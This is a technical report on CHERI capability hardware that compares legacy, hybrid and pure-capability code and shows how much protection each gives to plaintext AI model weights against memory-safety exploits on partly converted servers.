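# Hybrid and pure-capability CHERI on machine learning hosts, and what partial protection does for model weights

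## Background: capabilities, memory errors and where model weights lie unencrypted

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is an extension to processor instruction sets that the University of Cambridge and SRI International have developed since 2010. It replaces ordinary pointers, which hold only a memory address, with capabilities, which are hardware-protected pointers that also carry limits on what a program may do with them. CHERI aims to stop a class of programming errors that attackers have exploited for decades in C and C++ software. One processor can run old binaries (legacy code), code in which only selected pointers are capabilities (hybrid code) and code in which every pointer is a capability (pure-capability code), so an operator can adopt CHERI gradually.

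An operator might want to protect the weights of an AI model this way. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work of training into one file. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware to run the model.

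### How a memory error becomes a theft

In C, a pointer is an integer that doesn't record which object it belongs to or where that object ends. Suppose a server sets aside 256 bytes for a field of an incoming request, then copies in as many bytes as the request's header specifies. If the header specifies 4,000, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, and what the attacker gains depends on what that memory holds. It may hold return addresses or function pointers, which are stored numbers that determine which instruction runs next. By overwriting one, the attacker can steer the processor to instructions they choose, often fragments of the program's own code chained together. Overwriting a data pointer is less conspicuous, and makes the program later read from or write to an address the attacker picked.

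The same mistake in a read leaks memory directly. With Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, a client could ask the server to echo a short message, declare a much greater length, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay beyond the message in memory.

*Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) describes a more recent case in libwebp, Google's image library. An overflow in its decompression code went unnoticed for years despite fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input). Attackers used it to deliver NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, and on iPhones the attack required no action from the victim.

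In a use after free, which needs no overrun, the program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it, and the memory allocator gives the same bytes to a later request. If an attacker can fill those bytes with their own data, the program will follow the stale pointer and treat that data as the old object, including any function pointers it contained. If the reused memory holds a secret instead, the attacker can use the stale pointer to read it.

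Spatial memory safety means that a program never accesses memory outside an object's bounds, and temporal memory safety means that it never accesses an object after freeing it. C and C++ guarantee neither. The chip designer Arm cites research by Matt Miller of Microsoft that attributes about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year to memory safety errors.

Operating systems already separate programs from one another. The kernel gives each process a page table, which maps the process's virtual addresses to physical memory, and the memory management unit (MMU) applies that mapping at every access. One process cannot read another's private memory because its page table has no entry leading there. The page table gives little protection within a process, because it sets permissions for whole pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each, and those permissions apply to all the code in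 the process. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's computer security researchers, lists this coarse protection among the root causes of the memory safety problem. If one process both parses requests from the internet and holds model weights, the MMU will not stop an overflow in the parser from reading the weights.

### What a capability contains

CHERI attaches the missing information to the pointer. On a 64-bit processor, a capability occupies 128 bits, twice the width of an ordinary pointer, plus a one-bit tag that the hardware stores separately. The fields below follow *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019). *FRESCO* (2026), a paper on temporal safety, still describes the same width and separate tag.

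| Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A full 64-bit address | The place the pointer currently points to |
| Bounds | A lower and an upper limit, compressed | Every access must fall between them |
| Permissions | A mask of allowed uses | Separate control over loading and storing data, loading and storing capabilities, and fetching instructions |
| Object type | −1, or a label | Any value other than −1 seals the capability |
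| Tag | One bit, outside normal memory | Without it, the rest is plain data and authorises nothing |

Three full addresses and the other metadata would take 256 bits. CHERI halves this by storing the bounds relative to the address, in a format similar to floating point. Small objects get exact bounds, while larger ones need stricter alignment and some padding. A buffer holding many gigabytes of model weights therefore gets bounds of its own only if the allocator aligns and pads it correctly.

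A capability is valid only while its tag is set. Memory has one tag for each aligned 128-bit unit, stored in a table that ordinary loads and stores cannot address. When a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the hardware clears the tag, and the next attempt to use the capability fails.

Watson and colleagues give the formal definition of a load instruction for CHERI-MIPS, an early research version of CHERI. The processor checks the tag, then whether the capability is sealed, then whether it permits loading. It then computes the address and checks both ends of the access against the bounds. If any check fails, the processor raises an exception. It translates the address through the page table only after these checks pass, so CHERI's checks are in addition to the MMU's. In the example of the 256-byte buffer, the copy would stop at the 257th byte. CHERI stops the libwebp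 overflow in the same way, and Davis notes that this required no changes to the library's source code and that CHERI's developers did not know about the bug beforehand.

### Rules that the hardware enforces

Software cannot forge a capability, because a valid one can be derived only from another valid one, through an instruction meant for that purpose. An attacker who knows the exact address of the weights and can write any bytes into memory still cannot create a valid capability to them, because the written bytes have no tag.

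Software cannot widen a capability, because an instruction that derives one capability from another can keep or reduce its bounds and permissions but never add to them. At boot, the processor gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, and so on through the hypervisor and kernel to the application. Each step can narrow the capabilities it passes on but does not have to, and a component that receives or keeps a wide capability has access to everything that capability covers.

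The evidence for these rules is unusually strong. Light Blue Touchpaper reports a machine-checked proof, for the instruction set of an Arm prototype, that running code cannot enlarge the set of capabilities it can reach until control passes to another security domain. Arm's specification was 62,000 lines long, and work on the proof found three flaws that would have broken this property. Arm fixed them before manufacture. The proof covers the design but not errors in the physical chip or leaks through timing, and it assumes that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed. Since capabilities contain virtual addresses, a kernel that changes the mapping also changes which physical memory an existing capability reaches.

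Sealing a capability prevents code from modifying it or using it to access memory until a permitted operation unseals it. Code can still copy the sealed capability between registers and memory without losing its tag. One permitted operation combines unsealing with a jump. The processor checks that a sealed code capability and a sealed data capability have the same object type, then unseals both and runs the code with access to the data. A program can therefore give an untrusted component sealed capabilities to request a service without giving it direct access to the service's memory.

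Bounds and tags alone do not give temporal safety, because a capability remains valid after its object is freed. The usual remedy is revocation, in which the allocator quarantines freed memory and reuses it only after the system has found and invalidated the capabilities that still point into it. Davis reports a test of spatial and temporal safety on the web server nginx, using 14 vulnerabilities that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest, had added to its code without CHERI in mind. CHERI's own developers ran the test but did not choose the bugs. One vulnerability did not apply to the operating system under test. CHERI mitigated the other 13, and in 10 of them the faulty access or a double free triggered a trap. The remaining three were all uses after free, in which the stale pointer could still reach the old contents during quarantine. In one of these,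 some information still leaked. Most software can tolerate a small leak, but it may be enough to compromise a secret.

Two special registers matter for mixed software. The bounds and permissions of the default data capability (DDC) apply to every load and store made with an ordinary integer address, so legacy code still runs but can use its integer addresses only within the region that the DDC covers. The program counter capability (PCC) limits which instructions the processor may fetch, and the processor raises an exception if a jump leads outside the PCC's bounds.

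### Authority, compartments and trust

The authority of a piece of code is all the memory it can read, write or execute, directly or through capabilities it can reach. For example, if a component holds a capability to one small table, and that table contains a capability to the weights that the component has permission to load, the weights are also within the component's authority.

A compartment is a part of a program with less authority than the whole, such as an image decoder that can reach only its input, its output and its own working memory. An attacker who takes over the decoder gets only that authority. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the compartment's boundary or in code the decoder is allowed to call.

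The trusted computing base for a security property is the set of components that must behave correctly for the property to hold. Under CHERI, it still includes software. The hardware enforces a capability's bounds, but software sets them in several places, including, according to Davis, the kernel's memory-mapping call, the run-time linker, and the heap and stack allocators. If an allocator returns a capability that is too wide, the processor will enforce the wrong limits. In *Prior work on Linux adaptation*, the CHERI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes the technology, criticises an experimental Linux from Huawei because it appears to rebuild capabilities repeatedly from integer addresses without setting suitable bounds. In the Alliance's view, this makes its spatial protection ineffectual.

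Work on mixed software often uses three test platforms. Arm's Morello board, first released in January 2022, has a four-core 64-bit processor with CHERI extensions. Arm says the technology is early research and that it has no plan to put it into products. CheriBSD is a research operating system based on FreeBSD, and developers can compile both its kernel and its user programs as pure-capability code. However, CheriBSD (2026) warns in the July release notes that its compartments around libraries are "neither complete nor intended to be secure". According to the CHERI Alliance, Morello Linux combines a hybrid kernel with simple pure-capability programs, while its Debian distribution still runs as ordinary Arm code. None of these platforms is a machine learning server, so any claim about CHERI on such a server is an extrapolation from them.

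### Where the weights lie in plaintext

Encryption works well for weights in storage or crossing a network. RAND's scale of five security levels includes best-effort encryption of weights at the first level and encryption in transit at the second. But weights must be unencrypted while a model is running, because an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) multiplies them by incoming data, and methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Weights in this unencrypted form are called plaintext weights.

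A server may hold unencrypted model weights in several places. In a common arrangement, software on the main processor reads the encrypted file and decrypts it into host memory. The weights then pass through a staging buffer, also in host memory, to the accelerator's own memory, where they stay while the model runs. The host copies can remain after the transfer if nothing erases them. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way weights can be stolen, and warns that one such copy can defeat a system whose security is otherwise comprehensive.

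Confidential computing reduces the exposure of unencrypted weights by using hardware to isolate data in use from the rest of the machine. RAND includes it at its fourth security level, and in mid-2024 considered it promising but not ready for production. Code inside the isolated environment still handles the weights in plaintext, so memory errors in that code can expose them.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on the scale. RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. It includes all the measures of the lower levels and adds others, including a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware components, strong limits on who may supply software and hardware, and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but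 it is still a current target. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the level into a standard.

The assumed attacker is a leading state that has made stealing these weights a priority. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes organisations of more than 1,000 people, including hackers, saboteurs and human intelligence agents, that have government infrastructure and can work for years on one operation. RAND expects capable actors to hold several unreported software vulnerabilities at any time. It also counts 38 ways to steal weights, many of which CHERI cannot address because they do not involve memory safety, such as bribery or a break-in.

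On the software route, such an attacker can choose which component to attack, and would look for one that has both a memory error and authority to read the unencrypted weights. Who can still read the weights if an operator converts only some of the server's software to capabilities?

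## Legacy, hybrid and pure-capability code on one processor

A CHERI processor checks every memory access against a capability, including accesses by programs that predate CHERI. Brooks Davis, quoted by OSnews, says that an instruction can either name a capability explicitly or use an integer address, which the processor checks against the DDC or the PCC. Legacy, hybrid and pure-capability code differ in which of these methods their loads and stores use, and therefore in how much memory a faulty access can reach.

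### What a pointer is in each kind of code

Legacy code is compiled without capability support, and its existing binaries run unmodified. Its pointers are 64-bit integers, and the processor checks each load and store against the default data capability (DDC).

In hybrid code, the programmer chooses which pointers become capabilities. In C, the programmer marks them by adding the qualifier `__capability` to their declarations. A marked pointer takes 128 bits, and the processor checks accesses through it against the pointer's own bounds. Every other pointer remains a 64-bit integer, with accesses checked against the DDC. A hybrid program with no marked pointers therefore behaves like legacy code.

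Pure-capability code uses capabilities for all loads, stores and instruction fetches, according to the *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020). This applies to the pointers a programmer declares and to those the compiler generates, such as return addresses and the pointers a program uses to find its global variables.

| | Legacy code | Hybrid code | Pure-capability code |
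|---|---|---|---|
| A pointer is | An integer address | An integer address, or a capability if marked | Always a capability |
| Pointer size on a 64-bit processor | 64 bits | 64 bits, or 128 if marked | 128 bits |
| Register that limits a load or store | DDC | DDC, or the register holding the marked pointer | The register holding the pointer |
| Register that limits instruction fetches | PCC | PCC | PCC |
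| Work for the programmer | None | Choose and mark pointers, set their bounds, recompile | Recompile, and repair code that confuses pointers with integers |

Watson and colleagues report in the programming guide that the vast majority of the C and C++ source code they have seen needs little or no change to run as pure-capability code. Most problems come from code that treats a pointer as just a number. For example, a function might take a `long` argument, convert it to a pointer and read from it. This works with integer pointers because both types occupy 64 bits. In pure-capability code, the `long` has room only for the address, so the conversion produces a capability without a tag and the read traps. The programmer can fix this by declaring the argument as `intptr_t`, an integer type that CHERI C implements as a capability.

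The compiler warns about that conversion, but it misses some other faults. A capability keeps its tag only when stored at an address divisible by 16, and some custom memory allocators align only to 8 bytes. Copying a structure byte by byte also loses the tags of any pointers inside it, so CHERI's developers had to modify the standard sorting function `qsort`. Allocators, debuggers, run-time linkers and language runtimes need what the programming guide calls a modest but non-trivial porting effort. Runtimes that generate machine code while a program runs are among the harder ones to port.

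### Why the binaries do not fit together

A pointer occupies 8 bytes in legacy code and 16 bytes in pure-capability code. In a structure that contains two pointers, the second therefore starts at byte 8 in legacy code and at byte 16 in pure-capability code. If a pure-capability program passed this structure to a legacy library, the library would read the second pointer from byte 8 and get the other half of the first capability instead.

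A memory dump from a Morello board, printed for a different purpose in *Getting Started with CheriBSD 25.03* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues), illustrates this. One capability in the dump consists of the 64-bit value 0x403a8400, which is its address, followed by 0xdc5fc00047a08230, which encodes its bounds and permissions. A legacy library would read the second value as an address. If the library wrote an 8-byte pointer into a structure shared with a pure-capability program, it would overwrite half of a capability and clear its tag, and the program would trap when it next used that capability.

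Legacy and pure-capability code cannot easily exchange even a single pointer. A legacy function can use the address in a pointer it receives, but any pointer it returns is a plain integer, which a pure-capability caller cannot use to access memory.

For this reason, the CHERI compiler will not link a program built for one ABI with libraries built for another, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Software porting*, a page by the Cambridge and SRI project behind CHERI. Combining the two kinds of code in one program requires a wrapper that translates every pointer passed between them.

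CheriBSD avoids the problem by giving each process one ABI, either the pure-capability ABI, called CheriABI, or the hybrid ABI. Its kernel supports both, which FreeBSD Foundation's *CheriBSD ports* (2023) compares to a 64-bit FreeBSD kernel running programs compiled for 32-bit processors. The CheriBSD guide by Watson and colleagues explains that compilers build hybrid ABI packages almost exactly as they would for an ordinary Arm processor, and that these packages gain no memory protection. Despite the ABI's name, most of them contain what this report calls legacy code.

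### The same load, checked in two ways

Morello has two instruction encodings. A64 is the ordinary 64-bit Arm instruction set, and C64 is a variant for pure-capability code. According to *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* (Tratt, 2023), a program can switch between them while it runs, though programmers in high-level languages rarely see this. Arm defines a compiler macro, `__ARM_FEATURE_C64`, that source code can use to check which encoding the compiler is producing.

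Each general-purpose register has two names. For example, `c0` refers to a full capability with its tag, while `x0` refers only to the 64-bit address inside it. The CheriBSD guide shows a debugger stopping a small program just as it passes the text "Hello world" to the printing function. At that point, `x0` contains 0x1006e0. `c0` contains the same address together with bounds from 0x1006e0 to 0x1006ec, which is 12 bytes, enough for the 11 characters and the zero that ends a C string. Its permissions allow reading but not writing.

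Suppose the function tries to read a thirteenth byte, at 0x1006ec. A load in A64 normally takes its address from an `x` register. The processor derives a temporary capability from the DDC, sets its address to 0x1006ec, and checks its tag, permissions and bounds. If the DDC covers the whole address space, the read succeeds. A load in C64 normally takes its address from a `c` register, and the processor performs the same checks on the capability in that register. That capability's upper bound is 0x1006ec, so the read traps. Hybrid code compiled as A64 can also use a capability register explicitly, which is how it reads through a marked pointer.

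The 2014 CHERI design also added the base of the DDC (then called C0) to every integer address, so address 0 meant the start of the permitted region. According to the University of Cambridge, the DDC and PCC no longer relocate addresses by default in a later version of the specification. An integer address on current designs therefore normally refers to the same location whatever the DDC contains, and the DDC only determines whether the access is allowed.

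### One bug in three programs

A program has a 4,096-byte buffer at address 0x10000, and a secret begins immediately after it, at 0x11000. The valid indexes run from 0 to 4,095. A bug lets a remote user choose the index, and the user asks for 4,096. The program adds 4,096 (0x1000) to 0x10000 and tries to read one byte at 0x11000.

If the program is legacy code and its DDC is unrestricted, the check succeeds because the DDC covers every address in the process. The MMU also allows the read because the secret is in the same process's memory. The user receives the first byte of the secret and can request indexes 4,097, 4,098 and so on to get the rest.

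In hybrid code, if the programmer declared the buffer's pointer as an ordinary `char *`, the load goes through the DDC and returns the secret, just as before. If the programmer marked the pointer as a capability and gave it bounds from 0x10000 to 0x11000, the load traps. The pointer needs both the mark and the bounds, because a capability derived from an unrestricted DDC starts with the DDC's bounds and covers the secret until an instruction narrows it. The protection also ends if the program converts the marked pointer back to an integer, for instance to pass it to an older library, because a faulty read inside the library will again go through the DDC.

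In pure-capability code the programmer does not have to foresee which pointer will be misused, because the memory allocator sets the buffer's bounds before it returns the pointer. The read at index 4,096 traps, as does a read at any other index that would reach the secret. Under CheriABI the kernel turns the trap into a SIGPROT signal, which terminates the process by default. The attacker crashes the server but does not obtain the secret through this read.

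For a secret as large as a set of model weights, hybrid and pure-capability code differ mostly in how many pointers they protect. In hybrid code, marking the pointers to the weights limits what those pointers can do, but the buggy read in the example used a pointer to something else. To stop that read, the programmer would have had to mark the pointer it used, and nobody knows in advance which pointer a bug will involve.

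### Builds that resemble pure-capability code

A program can use wide pointers without having full protection. CHERI's developers have built other compilation modes to study performance on Morello, and CTSRD-CHERI's *ABIs, code generation, and compilation* warns against using those modes for security analysis.

The benchmark ABI works around a limitation of the prototype Morello chip. In pure-capability code, a jump into another library changes the bounds of the PCC. Morello's branch predictor predicts where a program will go next so the processor can start work early, but it cannot predict those bounds, so some instructions after the jump are delayed. The benchmark ABI gives the PCC global bounds for the whole run and jumps to integer addresses. Function pointers and return addresses still occupy 128 bits in memory, but the jump uses only the address part.

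The benchmark ABI weakens the protection against hijacked control flow. If an attacker overwrites a function pointer with ordinary data, a pure-capability program traps at the jump because the tag is gone. Under the benchmark ABI, the jump ignores the tag, so it would presumably go to the address the attacker wrote. Data pointers keep their bounds, so the read at index 4,096 still traps. But an attacker who can choose where the program jumps may be able to reach code that already holds a capability to the secret and use that code to read it.

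P128 gives up much more protection. It widens pointers to 128 bits so that researchers can measure how the extra memory use affects performance, but the generated code uses only the 64-bit address within each pointer. CTSRD-CHERI states that P128 uses capabilities no more than hybrid code does, so with an unrestricted DDC the example program would return the secret. A variant called P128 Forced GOT also makes the program look up the address of each global variable in a table. The lookup changes the performance measurement but adds no bounds checks.

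An operator could mistake a benchmark ABI program for a CheriABI program. On CheriBSD, the standard `file` command gives both programs the labels "C64" and "CheriABI", and distinguishes the benchmark ABI program only by an additional phrase later in the line. Anyone auditing a server would need to look for that phrase.

### Bounds around an 8 GiB tensor

The example buffer's size makes it easy to bound exactly. On 64-bit CHERI-RISC-V, a version of CHERI for the open RISC-V instruction set, capabilities can express exact bounds for any object of up to 4 KiB, at any address. The bounds of a larger object must start and end at multiples of some power of two.

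The programming guide gives a formula for that power. An object of *l* bytes must be aligned to 2^(E+3) bytes, where E is 52 minus the number of leading zeros in the 52-bit field formed by bits 13 to 64 of *l*.

A weight tensor (one of the large arrays of numbers that make up a model) might occupy 8 GiB, or 2^33 bytes. Bit 33 is the only one set in this length, with 31 zeros above it, so E is 52 − 31 = 21 and the tensor must start at a multiple of 2^24 bytes, or 16 MiB. It needs no padding, because 8 GiB is exactly 512 times 16 MiB. If the tensor were one byte longer, the upper bound would have to move to the next multiple, and the allocator would have to leave almost 16 MiB unused after the tensor, about 0.2% of its size. Morello uses a different number of bits for bounds and its exact figures differ, but CHERI processors have instructions that compute the right alignment and length for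 the machine.

Watson and colleagues define spatial safety as separation between allocations, meaning that a pointer to one allocation can never reach memory that belongs to another. They do not promise that every overrun will trap, and a read that runs past the end of a tensor into its own padding may succeed. The allocator has to make such reads harmless. For example, if the padding still contained weights from an earlier allocation, an overrun could read them.

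When a CheriABI program asks the kernel directly for a large region, the kernel rounds up the length and fills the gap with guard pages, which cause a fault on any access. Machine learning software often requests one large region and divides it up itself, in which case its own allocator must handle the rounding and padding. Suppose such an allocator places a 4 MiB input buffer directly against the weights. By the same formula, bounds for a buffer of that size must fall on multiples of 8 KiB. If the buffer's edge lies between two multiples, the usual instruction for setting bounds rounds outwards, and the resulting capability could include almost 8 KiB of weights. A stricter instruction raises an exception when it cannot set the exact bounds. An allocator that uses it, or that aligns and pads every buffer properly, avoids the leak, but recompiling the program does not make those changes.

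### Why CHERI's designers wanted mixed code

CHERI's designers chose to let one processor run legacy, hybrid and pure-capability code because earlier capability machines had failed to spread. In *The CHERI capability model* (ISCA 2014), Woodruff, Watson and colleagues argued that those machines were poorly compatible with existing software and often required rewriting it from the ground up. Bounds-checking schemes were easier to adopt but often sacrificed safety. To avoid both problems, the designers required that CHERI be deployable incrementally. Existing programs should "run without recompilation even as selected components, such as shared libraries," gained fine-grained protection.

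Their example was an unmodified web browser that calls an image library compiled to use capabilities. Given attacks like the one on libwebp, converting the decoder first removes a good deal of risk for little work. *CHERI*, which Watson, Woodruff and colleagues presented at the Oakland security conference the following year, extended the argument to compartments. It targeted the most security-critical code and the most vulnerable code, such as compression libraries, "while avoiding disruption to the remainder of the software stack".

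The paper also sketches how a program might change over time. At first, a legacy program that downloads files calls a pure-capability version of the compression library zlib through an ABI wrapper. Later, the downloader itself becomes pure-capability code and keeps its remaining legacy libraries in compartments. The range of possible designs ends with an operating system built entirely on capabilities. The "hybrid" in the paper's full title refers to a processor that combines capabilities with a conventional MMU, a broader meaning than in "hybrid code".

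This is a good argument for converting the riskiest components first. It gives much less reason to think that the unconverted components become safe in the meantime, and the designers did not claim that they do. Woodruff and colleagues state that legacy programs outside a sandbox have access to the full address space. In their browser example, an overflow in the converted decoder traps, but one in the browser's own code can still read anything in the process.

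The developers now generally advise against hybrid code, and they write in the current revision of the programming guide that it provides "little or no memory protection". They have used it mainly in systems software that connects pure-capability programs with code that does not use capabilities. Tratt agrees that hybrid code is unpopular among CHERI developers but thinks it deserves more attention, because restricting the DDC could create a lightweight kind of process within a process. He adds that it has survived in operating system kernels because converting a large kernel to pure-capability code is often too much work.

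### What exists in each ABI today

CheriBSD's hybrid and pure-capability kernels can both run programs of any ABI. An operator can therefore run a fully converted server program on a kernel that makes little use of capabilities internally, or legacy programs on a converted kernel. For other software, the CheriBSD guide gives these figures for release 25.03:

| ABI | Packages | Recommended use | Examples |
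|---|---|---|---|
| CheriABI (pure-capability) | About 10,000 | Security evaluation | SQLite, Git, Perl, the KDE desktop |
| Benchmark ABI | About 10,000 | Performance evaluation | Nearly everything available for CheriABI |
| Hybrid ABI | About 25,000 | Day-to-day use | Chromium, Firefox, Python, the Rust compiler |

The totals have barely changed since. In August 2026 CheriBSD's home page advertised more than 10,000 "memory-safe" packages and more than 26,000 "memory-unsafe" ones. CTSRD-CHERI's porting page lists about 9,000 and 24,000, probably from an earlier release. CheriBSD draws on a collection of over 34,000 pieces of third-party software, so fewer than a third are available as pure-capability code.

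Even that share overstates how much is ready for use. The CheriABI packages compile, but Watson and colleagues warn in the CheriBSD guide that many produce CHERI-related warnings nobody has audited, and that the developers have tested only a limited set. Packages may fail at run time. The guide suggests that the hybrid version may be better where reliability matters, but an operator who follows this advice gives up memory protection in those programs.

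The developers expect CheriABI packages to become the normal choice eventually. A paper for AsiaBSDCon (2026) sets out a plan to move CHERI support from CheriBSD into FreeBSD in time for version 16.0. The plan includes spatial safety in the kernel, and spatial and heap temporal safety in user programs. Large applications are taking longer. In the July 2026 release of CheriBSD, users of the pure-capability desktop still install the Chromium browser from the hybrid packages.

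## What unconverted code can reach in a mixed system

A CheriBSD desktop that runs Chromium as legacy code next to pure-capability programs is a mixed system, and a partly converted machine learning server would be another. In such a system, the authority of the faulty code limits what data it can expose, regardless of how the code that owns the data was compiled.

The rule follows from how the processor checks a load. It uses only the register that authorises the access, either the DDC or one holding an explicit capability, and compares the address with the bounds in that register. The check does not depend on who allocated the memory or how narrow the owner's pointer is, because CHERI keeps bounds in pointers and not in the memory they point to.

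Let R(C) be the authority of a piece of code C, as far as the page table allows:

R(C) = D ∪ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …

D is the region that the DDC covers while C runs. Each B is the region of one capability that C holds in a register or can load from memory it already reaches. An object is exposed to C if any part of it lies in R(C). The formula doesn't depend on the object's owner, so recompiling the owner doesn't shrink R(C) for any other code C.

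R(C) is what an attacker can reach by running instructions of their choice inside C. A single faulty access may reach much less because it uses only one pointer, which in pure-capability code usually covers one object. According to Watson and colleagues in their introduction to CHERI, a pure-capability process normally has an empty (NULL) DDC, so integer addresses reach nothing. In legacy code, every pointer is an integer that can address anything in D. A bug that lets an attacker choose the address of one read therefore exposes as much memory as taking over the whole program.

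### One address space

Suppose a server process keeps 8 GiB of weights at address 0x4000000000. Its loader is pure-capability code and holds a capability with exact bounds around the weights. The same process runs a legacy image decoder with a DDC that covers the whole address space. A bug in the decoder lets a remote user choose the address of a read, and the user chooses 0x4000000000. The DDC and the page table both allow the read, so the decoder returns the first byte of the weights. The loader's exact bounds don't prevent this because the decoder's read is checked against the DDC, not the loader's capability.

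In the reverse case, the loader is legacy code and the decoder is pure-capability code. The decoder's pointer covers only the uploaded image, so the same read traps even though the code that owns the weights is unconverted.

| | Legacy decoder | Pure-capability decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy loader | A bad read in either one can return the weights | A bad read in the decoder traps, but one in the loader can return the weights |
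| Pure-capability loader | A bad read in the decoder can return the weights | A read outside the object traps in both |

An operator who can convert only one component should usually choose the decoder, because it handles the attacker's input. CHERI's developers used this approach with Java, in what Watson and colleagues call a limited case study. Their prototype compiled the native C components of Java programs as pure-capability code, which let the Java virtual machine impose parts of its memory safety on them.

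The converted decoder's protection holds only if the code that passes control between it and the legacy loader replaces the DDC each time. The loader needs a wide DDC, and if that DDC stays in place while the decoder runs, an attacker who gains control of the decoder's instructions can switch to integer loads and read the weights.

### What legacy code can do to capabilities

Legacy code cannot forge a capability, because ordinary stores never set a tag. An attacker also cannot turn a damaged capability into an integer pointer. Each CHERI instruction takes either a capability or an integer, and Watson and colleagues explain that the tag never determines which one the processor uses. Dereferencing a capability that has lost its tag therefore causes a trap and does not fall back to the DDC.

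Legacy code can still destroy capabilities. If the decoder overwrites part of the loader's pointer, the hardware raises no exception then, because ordinary programs routinely overwrite old pointers, for instance when they reuse stack memory. The loader crashes when it next uses the pointer. This kind of damage can also happen without an attacker. According to the draft specification by RISC-V International (2024), the body that maintains the RISC-V instruction set, vector registers do not hold tags, so a copying routine built on vector instructions strips the tags from every capability it copies.

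A crash interrupts the service but does not give a thief the weights. The thief can gain more by corrupting ordinary data that converted code relies on. Suppose the loader sends the weights over a network connection whose number it stores as a plain integer. The legacy decoder can overwrite that integer with the number of the attacker's connection. The loader then reads the weights through a valid capability, within bounds, and sends them to the attacker. Every CHERI check passes, because the loader is allowed to read the weights and CHERI does not check where it sends them.

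Legacy code may also be able to move valid capabilities. CHERI versions of the C function `memcpy()` copy with capability loads and stores so that pointers keep their tags. If legacy and converted code in a process share such a function, and the DDC permits loading and storing capabilities, an attacker who controls the function's arguments through a legacy bug could copy a wide capability over a narrow one. Converted code that then used the wide capability would not trap, because the capability is valid.

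### An attacker with capability instructions

A legacy binary contains no capability instructions, but an attacker who can run code in its process can still execute them. On Morello, the attacker's code can name capability registers or switch to the C64 encoding, and the RISC-V draft allows much the same. According to RISC-V International, user programs can read and write the `ddc` register without the permission that other system registers may require. The unprivileged `YMODESWY` instruction switches the program from integer addresses to capabilities. Version 0.9.8 of the specification renamed the bit that records the mode, but the release notes, *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1*, describe the hybrid extension's functionality as identical.

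An attacker inside a hybrid process can copy the default data capability (DDC) into a general register and derive other capabilities from it. This gains them little if the DDC is unrestricted, because loads that use integer addresses already reach all of the process's memory. It matters more if someone has narrowed the DDC. The attacker cannot widen it, but can search the region it covers for stored capabilities and use any that grant access to memory outside that region. An attacker who can only chain together fragments of existing code needs fragments that contain capability instructions, and a hybrid system library is a likely place to find them.

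CHERI-RISC-V appears to let privileged software switch capabilities off. Slides by Kurd (2024), an engineer at the chip designer Codasip, list "per-privilege enables" in the registers `menvcfg` and `senvcfg` among the changes in version 9 of the CHERI specification. Firmware controls the first register, and the kernel controls the second, which governs user programs. A kernel could presumably clear the enable bit whenever it runs a legacy process, so an attacker there could not use any stray capabilities. However, the setting applies to a privilege level, and a process that mixes legacy and pure-capability code needs capabilities switched on throughout.

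A chip designer can also leave out support for legacy code. *CHERI standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) describes hybrid mode as an option on the base architecture. A processor without it has no DDC and cannot run ordinary RISC-V binaries, so it can't host a mixed system of this sort. An operator who needs even one legacy program could not use such a processor.

### Separate processes

If legacy and converted code run in different processes, the page tables keep their private memory separate, as on any processor, and CHERI adds nothing to that separation. Capabilities contain virtual addresses, so a capability carried from one process into another would refer to different memory there, or to none. Watson and colleagues report that they changed the FreeBSD kernel to prevent capabilities from flowing improperly between processes.

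CheriBSD's *Userlevel process environments* includes a process list with both CheriABI and hybrid processes. In it, `sshd`, which accepts remote logins, runs as a CheriABI process, and the `bash` shell runs as a hybrid process on the same kernel. The standard `procstat` command labels the first "FreeBSD ELF64C" and the second "FreeBSD ELF64", so an operator can check which ABI each process uses. A memory error in `bash` cannot expose the private memory of `sshd`, but it can expose everything in `bash`, just as on an ordinary Arm machine.

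Running legacy code in a separate process protects model weights much better than a shared address space does, provided the legacy process doesn't need them. If the converted server puts the weights in memory that both processes map, the legacy process can access them. It can also access them if it has permission to attach a debugger to the server. Both processes also depend on the kernel, which can read the memory of either.

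### Hybrid and pure-capability kernels

Developers can compile CheriBSD with a hybrid or a pure-capability kernel. According to CheriBSD's *Kernel compilation modes*, the hybrid kernel lets user programs use capabilities but makes "relatively little use" of them in its own implementation. The pure-capability kernel has spatial protection inside components such as the network stack and the system-call layer. Pure-capability processes have the same bounds on their own pointers under either kernel.

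The hybrid kernel does protect its callers from one kind of kernel error. When a pure-capability program asks the kernel to read a file into a buffer, it passes the kernel a capability for that buffer, and the kernel writes through it. If the program or the kernel gets the length wrong, the write cannot run past the end of the buffer into the program's other memory. Watson and colleagues achieved this by marking the pointers in system-call arguments as capabilities.

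The kernel's other pointers are mostly integers, and the DDC has to cover all the memory they use. That often includes all of physical memory, which 64-bit kernels commonly map into their own address space. If a bug in a hybrid kernel's network stack lets a malformed packet choose the address of a read, the read can return weights that belong to a pure-capability process. This requires no bug in the process's own code, and the process's bounds do not apply to the kernel's pointer.

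Attackers have used kernel bugs of this sort remotely. *Complete spatial safety for C and C++ using CHERI capabilities* (Richardson, 2020) describes how the WannaCry ransomware infected hundreds of thousands of machines through a buffer overflow in Windows file sharing. That part of Windows ran in the kernel.

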